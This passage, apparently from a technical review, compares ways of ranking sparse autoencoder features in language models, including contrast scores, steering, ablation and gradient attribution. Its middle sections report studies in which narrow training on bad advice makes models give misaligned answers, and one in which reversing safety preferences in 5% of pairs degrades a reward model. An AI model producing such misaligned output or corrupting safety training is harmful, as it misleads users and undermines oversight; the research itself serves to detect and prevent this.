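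The second test was for candidates that didn't react to inserted words. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and strongest examples and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Non-reasoning texts that fit the guess counted if the feature's activation rose above half of its highest value on the reasoning texts. Paraphrases that kept the reasoning of the strongest examples but changed the wording counted if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value. The model had up to 10 rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

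None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 tested in three further models. Gemini classed 236 of the 248 as false leads with high confidence. Many of the features fired on phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others fired on formal phrasing such as "We are given".

The result held when the researchers ranked features by AUC and by smoothed frequency ratio instead, on one layer of one model: 95% and 96% of the top 100 reacted to inserted words. However, both rankings drew on features that had already passed the same minimum values for $d$ and AUC, which weakens this evidence. The two top-100 lists have the same average $d$ and AUC, which suggests that the minimum values did more than the scores to determine which features made the lists.

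They also steered one model with each of its top three candidate features, at twice the feature's highest natural value. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. On competition mathematics, it stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. Some of these changes were large, though the paper describes them as minimal. Steering never improved the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that these features drive reasoning. It doesn't show that the features are irrelevant either, because adding any direction at that strength may disrupt the model.

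The significance of the zero out of 248 depends on the definition. To qualify, a feature must fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and keep firing when the reasoning is reworded. Hardly any feature may be able to meet this standard. The search looks for a few failures and doesn't measure how often the feature fails on ordinary text, and Tian and colleagues found that even features with good labels sometimes don't fire on text that should trigger them. Running the same search on undisputed features, such as one for Arabic text, would show how hard the test is to pass. Ma and colleagues limit the result to single features with a single meaning, which leaves open that a feature responds partly to wording and partly to reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features.

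The insertion test is the more useful result for a ranked list. We can't tell from a high contrast score which of the many differences between two sets of texts a feature detects, and in this case a few words were often enough to activate it.

### Why sparsity favours stable word cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that the activation vector on a reasoning text has two parts:

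$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that is the same in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. Suppose also that the dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles. The sparse code $z$ minimises

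$$\lVert h-Wz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the decoder directions. Because the directions are at right angles, each feature value has its own separate solution. It equals the component of $h$ in that direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the component is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

The cue is one component of size $a$, so it loses $\lambda/2$ and otherwise survives. The variable part consists of many components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows. Once most of them are below $\lambda/2$, the code drops nearly all of the variable part. The average squared length that remains is at most

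$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Take $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so both parts are equally large and the threshold is 0.25. The cue keeps a value of 0.75 however many other directions there are. The code keeps about 42% of the variable part's squared length if that part spreads over four directions, but only about 0.24% if it spreads over 100. The cue and the reasoning contribute equally to the activation vector in this example, yet someone using a contrast score calculated on the features would find almost nothing except the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values.

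The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the language model represented "checking an earlier step" in the same direction every time, that direction would survive just as the cue does. The theoretical model also describes how a finished dictionary encodes a vector, but not how training forms the dictionary. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that.

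### Contrast shortlists that an intervention confirmed

In other studies, researchers used a contrast score to shortlist features, then changed those features and observed the model's behaviour. In the best-known case, the persona study, Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activation rose after training on bad advice. They gave both versions of the model the same 44 test prompts, so high scores couldn't come from differences between prompts. They could when Ma and colleagues compared mathematics with web text.

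The 10 features that Wang and colleagues kept after steering ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by rise in activation. The four with the strongest effects were all in the top 100, but steering only the top 100 would have missed the other six. The contrast score made steering practical, but the order within the shortlist was only a rough guide to the effects of steering. Gradient-based attribution can estimate the effects of many more features than anyone could steer one at a time.

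Subtracting the toxic persona feature suppressed malicious answers in the retrained models. Adding it produced more advice to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A ranking by effect would therefore depend on which kind of misbehaviour is measured.

These features also look different from the word detectors that Ma and colleagues found. Many stay active over long stretches of a document, and the particular words they fire on have no obvious connection to their meaning. The toxic persona feature fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by their rise on the training data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features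 were still in the top 100.

They describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, and a language model could grade it reliably. A short round of narrow training had caused it, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most.

A model retrained on bad medical advice also changes because it has seen a lot of medical text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, remove this effect by training a second copy on good advice from the same domain and subtracting its activations:

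$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\,\text{bad advice}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{good advice}}$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ on the same 44 prompts. Features that rise only because the training was about medicine should cancel out. They did this for medical, legal and security advice on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

Even with this control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with misalignment. Many were about conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers therefore read the labels and selected about 30 features per model whose labels mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Of the 126 features selected, 25 produced misaligned answers when steered. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced them in 62% of responses, compared with at most 35% after training that model on bad advice.

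Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation shift and its effect when steered. A feature's firing rate didn't predict the effect either, with a correlation of 0.17 across 23 features, which is well within chance. Choosing features by label did help. In three of the models, steering the features chosen this way produced misaligned responses 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for 50 random features from the same top 200.

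The bottom of the list was also useful. It included features that became less active after training on bad advice, such as one in Llama for text in which the assistant describes its role. Increasing that feature's activation in the model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. A ranking that keeps only the largest increases would miss such features.

Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes from it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether it does more directly, by restricting features during training. They took the features with the largest rises and falls and kept those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the retrained one. They ranked these by the strongest effect each could have while incoherent answers stayed below a limit. They then trained the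 original model on bad advice again, adding a penalty whenever a selected feature moved in the harmful direction.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used features they had found with bad financial advice to cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, on test prompts not used to choose the features. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model became about 4% worse at the narrow task of giving bad advice in the training domain. When training went on much longer, misalignment returned, and they found signs that the model had begun to rely on other features or layers. The shortlist therefore contained features that matter for this behaviour, but probably not all the features that could produce it.

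All of this is compatible with the results on reasoning, because Wang and colleagues and the two follow-ups tested how features affect the output, while Ma and colleagues mainly tested what activates them. A feature that detects only the word "wait" would fail as a reasoning feature, but it might still make a model say "wait" more often and perhaps then check its work.

### Describing how two sets of texts differ

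If the goal is to describe texts, a word detector can be a correct answer. Someone comparing two chatbots' replies may well want to know that one says "wait" more often. For this purpose, Jiang and colleagues rank features by the difference in document firing rate. With more than two collections, they take a feature's rate in the target collection and subtract its highest rate in any other collection, so a feature scores well only if it is more common in the target than in every other collection.

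The test of the method used two datasets with known differences. One contained film descriptions labelled by genre, and the other contained a model's answers to the same questions in different tones. GPT-5 compared each of the top five features with the known difference and gave 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. An average of 0.75 could mean that half of the features matched exactly and the other half were only related, so it isn't the share of features that were correct. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, one top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

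On real data, Jiang and colleagues based their final claims on a language model's labels rather than on the features. After one model had turned the top features into hypotheses, another read every response and recorded whether it had the stated property. This confirmed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invites further interaction 46 points more often. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made structured thinking 19 points more common in its answers to coding problems. On average, the hypotheses from the SAE described larger differences than those from a language model that compared the responses directly, and the direct comparison cost two to eight times as much. The same feature values can also reveal concepts that unexpectedly occur together in a collection.

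Scoring each feature separately can fill the top of a list with near-duplicates. HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, instead selects features together. As Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) explain in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, it has three steps. An SAE trained on embeddings of whole texts turns each document into a list of feature values. A regression then finds the features that best predict an outcome $y$, such as the party of a speaker, and a language model describes each selected feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it. The regression is a LASSO, which chooses weights $\beta$ to minimise

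$$\ell(y,Z\beta)+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

Here $Z$ holds the feature values and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the method ranks the remaining features by the size of their weights. A feature gets a large weight only if it improves the prediction beyond what the other features provide. If exclamation marks appeared almost only in replies that also praise the user's work, feature B could lose most of its weight to C, even though B's contrast is larger. A feature can also disappear from the list because a similar one took its place, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

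Peng and colleagues, whose group developed the method, count it as one of two main successes of SAEs in finding unknown concepts. But the method finds whatever predicts the outcome, which may include features that predict it for reasons the researcher doesn't care about. Xu, Liu and Ai give the example of national parks, which predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

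The flattery example could have the same problem. Suppose 800 of the flattering replies but 200 of the ordinary ones are about the user's creative writing, and a poetry feature fires in 90% of replies about creative writing and in no others. The feature would fire in 72% of flattering replies and 18% of ordinary ones, a difference of 54 percentage points, and would rank above all five features in the table. But among replies about creative writing, it would fire in 90% of both flattering and ordinary replies, so the difference would be zero.

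Xu and colleagues build this comparison into the regression. The researcher names a covariate, such as the topic, and the method subtracts each topic's average from the feature values and from the outcome before fitting the LASSO. It also gives rare topics more weight so that common ones don't dominate the fit. A second version instead adds products of features and covariates to the regression, which allows a feature to be positively associated with the outcome in one group and negatively in another.

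They tested both versions on summaries of bills in the US Congress, arranged so that the true differences were known, and scored the hypotheses from 0 to 1 by similarity to the true answer. When the topics of interest were rare, the standard LASSO scored 0.39 and the first version scored 0.73, about as high as a language model given examples chosen using the true answer. When a difference changed direction between two periods, the second version scored 0.60 and the standard LASSO scored 0.48. Neither version clearly beat the standard method in the situation the other was designed for, so a researcher has to know which problem to expect before choosing one.

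The evidence from real data is more limited. On congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses that only the new method found at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those that only the standard LASSO found. This comparison used only five hypotheses per method and two experts per dataset. The method also cannot correct for a covariate that nobody has named.

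### Letting a language model judge relevance

Contrast scores leave irrelevant features near the top, so researchers often have a language model judge which ones fit the goal. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses and supplies the feedback for its training. They had pairs of responses in which one was preferred for safety and the other rejected. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ as feature $i$'s total activation on the preferred and rejected responses, their contrast score is

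$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all features and keeps the scores of features with little total activation low. If each feature in the flattery example is equally strong in both groups when it activates, the scores are about 0.35 for feature C, 0.25 for B, 0.12 for D, 0.04 for E and zero for A. Shi and colleagues ranked features by the absolute value of $s_i$, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and kept the 32 it rated 5.

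GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same safety relevance rating to over 80% of 500 random features, and their ratings never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o also rated the 100 features with the highest contrast scores and 100 random ones. Ratings for the high-contrast features clustered near 5, while those for the random features were spread more evenly over the scale, so the contrast score finds features that look relevant to safety. The spread also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o and the humans agreed because nearly every feature received the same rating.

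Shi and colleagues used the selected features to find the training pairs that were most informative about safety. They then reversed the preference in 5% of all pairs, starting with the most informative. The smaller of their two reward models fell from 92.3 to 71.8 on a safety benchmark but kept its score for general chat. Reversing random pairs had almost no effect on safety. The experiment tested the contrast score and the ratings together, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

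GPT-4o and the human annotators saw the same examples of text on which the feature fires. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o reads such examples much as people do, but if the examples misrepresent the feature, both will be misled in the same way. This may have happened with the study's top-ranked feature. GPT-4o gave it a 5 and described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But its contrast score is +0.59, so it is more active in the responses that were preferred for safety. One possible explanation is that it fires whenever such material comes up, including in refusals. A judge who reads only the description would take the feature for a sign of unsafe responses.

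A judge that sees only the label has even less information. Suppose the examples used to label feature D all involved users who were wrong about capital cities, and the label became "geography questions". A judge rating features for relevance to flattery would give it the lowest rating, and because nobody tests the features that a judge rejects, the mistake would probably go unnoticed. A feature with no label, like the 4,015 in the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used, can't get a rating. Even an accurate label isn't enough when the goal concerns the model's output. A judge rating features for their ability to make Gemma 2 write about hair would have missed the feature that does this, because it doesn't fire on hair words.

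Testing a random sample of the remaining candidates can show how much the judge misses. Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random features in each of three models, which provides such a sample. In Llama and Gemma 2, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.06%, so no feature in the sample can have exceeded 3%. Selecting by label therefore probably missed little in those two models, although with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of the pool could still have effects above that limit. Features outside the top 200 were never labeled or steered, so the sample provides no evidence about them.

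## Ranking by effect on the model's output

Researchers need to intervene on a feature to show that it affects the model's output, because contrast scores and labels are only suggestive evidence. They either change the feature and run the model again, or estimate the result of the change from gradients. The ranking depends on how they change the feature, which output they measure and how they average over texts.

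### Four ways to measure an effect

Let $F(x)$ be the output of interest, expressed as one number, when the activation vector at a chosen layer is $x$. Adding a change $\Delta$ to that vector has the effect

$$F(x+\Delta)-F(x)$$

For zero-ablation, $\Delta=-f_i(x)\,d_i$. For mean-ablation, $\Delta=(\mu_i-f_i(x))\,d_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average value, so mean-ablation also has an effect where the feature is inactive. Researchers usually make the change at every token in a text at once.

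Small-step steering measures a slope. We move the activation vector a short distance $s$ along the decoder direction, then the same distance the other way, and divide the difference in output by the distance between the two points:

$$\frac{F(x+s\,d_i)-F(x-s\,d_i)}{2s}$$

The result is the effect per unit of the decoder direction, and it doesn't depend on whether or how strongly the feature fires.

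Gradient attribution estimates any of these effects without changing anything. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how fast the output rises with each number in $x$. If the output followed a straight line from there, the change $\Delta$ would have the effect $\Delta\cdot\nabla F(x)$, which for zero-ablation is

$$-f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i\cdot\nabla F(x)\bigr)$$

Attribution is attractive because it takes far less compute than ablation. Mean-ablating each of the 65,536 features in the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used would take about 131 million runs of the model for the 2,000 replies in the flattery example. Zero-ablation can skip inactive features, but if 1,000 different features fire in each reply, it still takes 2 million runs. Attribution takes 2,000 forward runs and 2,000 backward passes, because a single backward pass covers every feature in a reply. A common compromise is to shortlist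 features by attribution and then ablate or steer with only those.

### The choice of output and texts

Three outputs are common. The loss is $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next in the text. The KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before the change, $p$, with the one after it, $q$:

$$\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The third is the probability of one answer, or its logarithm.

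Suppose a chatbot gives "great" a probability of 0.3 as the next word and "excellent" a probability of 0.1, and ablating a feature swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.22, a clear effect. The loss rises by 1.1 if the text continues with "great", falls by 1.1 if it continues with "excellent" and otherwise stays the same. The total probability of a flattering word doesn't change, so someone studying flattery would find no effect. KL divergence is useful for finding any feature that affects the model's predictions, including the dense features that track uncertainty. The probability of one answer is more suitable for a narrow question.

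KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its gradient at the unchanged activation vector is zero for every feature. A gradient estimate therefore has to use the gradient at another point. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) gives a general formula that takes the gradient in a second, reference run and multiplies it by the difference between the two runs.

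Their experiments also show that the ranking depends heavily on the texts used. In a small model, Pythia-70m, they looked for 56 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement in 2025. On prompts that test agreement, the top 5% of features by attribution included 55 of the 56. On generic text, the share recovered fell to 4%. Marks and colleagues had also used attribution to find their features, so the 55 matches are weak evidence that the method finds the right ones. The drop on generic text is more informative, because it shows that a list of the important features for one collection of texts can miss nearly all the features that matter for another.

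Raw scores are not comparable between layers either. In Gemma 2 2B, the score a feature needed to be in the top 2% of its layer was 20 times higher in layer 1 than in layer 23. A single ranking of both layers would probably put mostly layer 1 features at the top.

### How the firing rate returns

To rank features over a whole collection, we have to combine effects from many documents. Let $e_i(u)$ be the effect of zero-ablating feature $i$ in document $u$. The effect is zero in every document where the feature doesn't fire, so the average over all $N$ documents is

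$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_u e_i(u)=\frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{u:\,i\text{ fires}}e_i(u)=r_i\,\bar e_i$$

For any output, a feature's average effect is exactly its firing rate times $\bar e_i$, its average effect when active. Attribution for zero-ablation factors the same way because it also multiplies by the feature's value.

In the flattery example, the output is the probability that the chatbot's next sentence flatters the user. The effect when active is how many percentage points that probability falls when we ablate the feature in a reply where it fires. The table's values for this effect are invented. The last column assumes that the output responds linearly and that each feature always fires at the same strength.

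| Feature | Label | Firing rate | Effect when active | Average effect, zero-ablation | Average size of effect, mean-ablation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | full stop | 97.75% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| B | exclamation mark | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | praise for the user's work | 16% | 2 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| D | agrees with a user who is wrong | 3.1% | 20 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| E | one rare surname | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

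The full-stop feature ranks above D by average effect, although D has twenty times the effect when it fires. So a score based on interventions can still rank punctuation first.

Mean-ablation gives a different order. With a straight-line response, the signed effects of mean-ablation cancel out over the collection, so we have to average their sizes. The feature moves by $(1-r_i)$ of its strength in the documents where it fires and by $r_i$ of its strength in the others, which makes the average size

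$$2\,r_i(1-r_i)\,\bar e_i$$

This is small for features that almost never fire or almost always fire. Mean-ablation hardly changes the full-stop feature because that feature is nearly constant, so D ranks first. Zero-ablation measures how much the model depends on the feature being present, while mean-ablation measures how much it depends on the feature varying from text to text.

The average effect is the right figure for explaining most of the model's behaviour on a collection, for instance to decide which features a simplified copy of the model must keep. Suppressing a rare, serious behaviour requires the effect when active. That figure is computed from only $n_i$ documents (62 for D and one for E), so a ranking should print the count next to it. Neither figure is right for steering, which can activate the feature in any document, so the slope or a trial at the intended strength is more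 relevant. Choosing a monitor requires none of these figures.

Averaging positive and negative effects can hide a feature's influence. A feature that raises the probability of flattery by 10 percentage points in half of the replies where it is active, and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, has an average effect of zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but then noise can't cancel out, so every active feature gets a positive score.

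### Why activation statistics cannot fix an effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations and contrast scores, which need only ordinary runs of the model, cannot in general replace interventions.

For example, suppose two texts produce the activation vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with outputs 0 and 1. A model whose output equals the first number in the vector fits both observations, and so does a model whose output equals the first number plus five times the second. Any correlation, contrast score or regression calculated from these observations is therefore the same for both models. But adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0 in one model and by 5 in the other. Replacing the five with another number can give any effect, including a negative one.

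The proof extends this to any number of texts. If the average change that an intervention makes is not a linear combination of the differences between the observed activation vectors, the observations are compatible with any value, positive or negative, of the intervention's first-order effect (the straight-line estimate).

This condition held by a wide margin in the experiments. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group in the test data had at most eleven prompts, so its activation vectors could differ along at most ten independent directions, although the vectors had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For a typical feature, more than 99.9% of the steering change lay outside the observed directions.

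The theorem concerns guarantees, so activation scores could still be good guides in practice. It also allows any model that differs from the real one by a suitable linear term, and knowing more about how language models behave might rule out many of these. A large, varied collection would cover more directions. But anyone who can run a backward pass has little reason to rely on such assumptions, because the gradient gives the missing slopes directly.

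### Where a regression goes wrong

A ranking score such as a correlation doesn't predict how far the output will move. To predict this, Guo and colleagues fit a probe, a regression of the output on how far the activation vector at the final token points along the feature's decoder direction. They multiply the regression slope by the average change in that quantity to predict the effect of an intervention. They show that this prediction differs from the gradient attribution by the sum of three terms, and they give a toy case for each.

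One term comes from curvature. Suppose a number is equally often −1 and 1, and the output is its cube. The probe fits a line through the two observed points, which has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. If we add 1 to the number, the probe predicts that the output will rise by 1, and the gradient predicts a rise of 3. The actual average rise is 4, so the gradient's prediction is closer but still too low.

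Another term comes from correlated quantities. Suppose two numbers are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, although changing the first alone doesn't affect the output. In the flattery example, a probe could attribute an effect of praise to exclamation marks in the same way. This term also covers the mismatch when the probe reads only the final token but ablation changes the whole text.

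The last term arises when the size of the change and the sensitivity of the model vary together. Suppose a number is 0 on half of the texts and 2 on the other half, the output is a quarter of its square, and the number is ablated to zero. The average change is −1 and the average slope is 0.5, so the probe predicts −0.5. The gradient estimate multiplies change by slope on each text before averaging, which gives −1 because the number changes only on the texts where the slope is steepest. The output actually falls from 1 to 0 on half of the texts, an average change of −0.5, so in this case the probe is correct and the gradient estimate is twice as large as it should be.

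Multiplying a feature's average activation by the average gradient saves work but leaves out this last term. The shortcut is most likely to fail for rarely active features, because their activations vary a lot relative to their average. Among the features that Guo and colleagues selected, the omitted part of the attribution was larger than the part the shortcut keeps in 34% to 52% of cases in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and in 17% in Llama.

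### Gradient predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues used eleven tasks, such as completing a country's capital or adding two numbers, and one SAE on each of four models. They measured the output as the log probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task. They chose candidate features with FDFI, an existing importance statistic that accounts for correlations between features but uses only the features' activations and the model's outputs.

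One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first raises this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403. Ablating the first feature moves the activation vector four times as far as ablating the 23rd, but in a direction that barely affects this output. Gradients predicted both results, with estimates of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

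Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that accepted only cases where attribution had done better than FDFI. Only this case qualified, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is. The two features rank in the same order on two other prompts, but the effects are much smaller. Ablating the 23rd feature raises "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629, while ablating the first changes neither by more than 0.001.

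The broader evidence comes from ablating selected features one at a time and comparing the result on each prompt with the two predictions. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the output.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
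| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

Sign agreement is 91% to 97% for gradients and 17% to 35% for probes. The probes score worse than guessing mostly because the comparison includes only ablations with some effect and treats a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the final token. A probe that averages over all tokens largely avoids these zeros, but it still overstated effects, and its sign differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. Mean errors are a fairer comparison, and they are lower for gradients in every model. The gradients' correlations of about 0.6 in the Gemma models are only moderate, however, so a gradient ranking of single ablations in those models will misplace many features.

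Steering shows more precisely where the linear approximation stops being accurate. For very small steps, the gradient estimate matched the measured slope almost perfectly for all 380 features tested. This mainly confirms that the gradient was calculated correctly, since a very small step measures the gradient itself. The regression slopes for the same features were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

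Guo and colleagues measured larger steps in multiples of each feature's maximum activation, the highest value it reached on the test prompts. At a step of one maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features chosen with FDFI, depending on the model. At five, the range was 65% to 74%. They also checked how often attribution ranked the feature with the steepest response first among the candidates for a task. It did so in all 28 combinations of model and task at a step of one standard deviation, but in 16 at one maximum activation, 10 at two and 5 at five. Chance would give about 3. Ma and colleagues steered their reasoning features at twice the highest natural value, a strength at which attribution often ranks the wrong feature first.

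Guo and colleagues tested whether attribution selects better sets of features. For each task, they used some of the prompts to choose up to 10 features, then ablated those features together on the remaining prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by regression slope in all 28 combinations. Attribution also beat a contrast score, the difference in mean activation between prompts with high and low outputs, in 24 combinations, and FDFI in 23. However, FDFI was better on average in Gemma 2 2B, and the overall difference between attribution and FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The design of the comparison favours attribution, because sets are ranked by the size of the ablation effect, which attribution estimates. Whether a larger effect is better depends on the purpose of the intervention.

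Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, had earlier tested a similar score, which they call GradSAE, on questions about short passages. For each question, they multiplied every feature's value by the gradient of the model's answer and averaged the products over the tokens, keeping only features with a positive influence. They used questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly, so its accuracy before ablation was 100%. Ablating the 10 features with the highest GradSAE scores lowered the share of exactly correct answers to 51.2%, while ablating the 10 with the highest mean activation lowered it only to 91.8%. Ablating just the top feature lowered it to 80.5% when features were ranked by GradSAE and to 94.8% when they were ranked by mean activation.

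They then tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage by swapping in that question's top features. Swapping in 10 features produced the other answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they chose features by mean activation. Swapping in more features lowered the success rate, which they attributed to poorer reconstruction. The features an answer depends on could therefore be used to break that answer easily, but they were much less useful for producing a different one.

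### Choosing features to steer with

Arad and colleagues designed a score specifically for steering. Their input and output scores both start from the logit lens, which passes a feature's decoder direction directly to the model's final prediction step and lists the 20 tokens it would promote most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in this list.

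The output score measures whether amplifying the feature really promotes the listed tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that then ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is the increase in

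$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Computing the output score takes one run per feature. How often a feature fires doesn't affect this score, because the prompt is fixed and the researchers set the feature's strength.

In both sizes of Gemma 2 studied, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the reverse. Features in between tended to score low on both, so the two scores don't describe everything a feature can do. A few features scored high on both, and steering with them often had odd effects. Steering with one whose list begins with "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

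Dropping features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the number of listed tokens in the steered texts. Part of this increase is expected, because the score and the test use the same list. A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered answers from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and following the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published SAE results, but their own run without filtering already scored higher than those results. Filtering raised that run's score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another (1.2 times). Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored 1.07. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, so they don't apply to concepts that have no high-scoring feature.

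Labels are also a poor guide to steering, though the best-known evidence for this is indirect because it compares whole SAEs rather than individual features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for interpretability, by testing its features' labels, and for steering, using the AxBench grades. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.30 for the two scores. This means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

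This compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a good label steers better than one with a bad label in the same dictionary, which is what someone ranking features needs to know. The agreement also varied with sparsity, from 0.54 among the SAEs with about 50 active features per token to slightly negative among those with about 520 or 820.

They then propose a score for single features, Δ Token Confidence. Let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the $k$ highest probabilities in the model's next-token distribution, and let

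$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

This method ranks features by the absolute change in $C_k$ when each feature is amplified. It requires one ordinary run and one run per feature, but no concept or list of tokens.

Steering with features chosen this way scored 0.33, 0.40 and 0.29 on the three models, compared with 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26 for features chosen by output score and 0.13, 0.17 and 0.14 without selection. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these scores imply about 30%. Some of the improvement may come from the procedure, which sorts features into tiers, tests how well each tier steers and keeps the best one for each SAE.

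The score can miss a change in the model's preferred answer, because the formula uses only the sizes of the probabilities, not which answers they belong to. If amplifying a feature changes "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4 and "no" from 0.4 to 0.6, the score is zero, while the KL divergence is 0.08. By contrast, a feature that only makes the model more or less certain, like the dense pair that Sun and colleagues found, would score highly without steering towards any topic.

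Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that the link with interpretability disappears after selection, with a tau of −0.07. That tau relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so more interpretable SAEs could still steer somewhat better after selection even with a tau near zero.

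### Whether rare features matter more

Sarkar and Deka report that in most SAEs, features that fire more often are less likely to be important. We might expect the reverse, because the average effect is the firing rate times the effect when active. They scored each feature by the average size of its gradient times its value and, in their main experiments, called the top 2% causal. Across 20 SAEs from four families, the correlation between firing rate and causal membership was between −0.70 and −0.10 in three families and +0.74 in the fourth, TopK. They attribute the exception to the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires.

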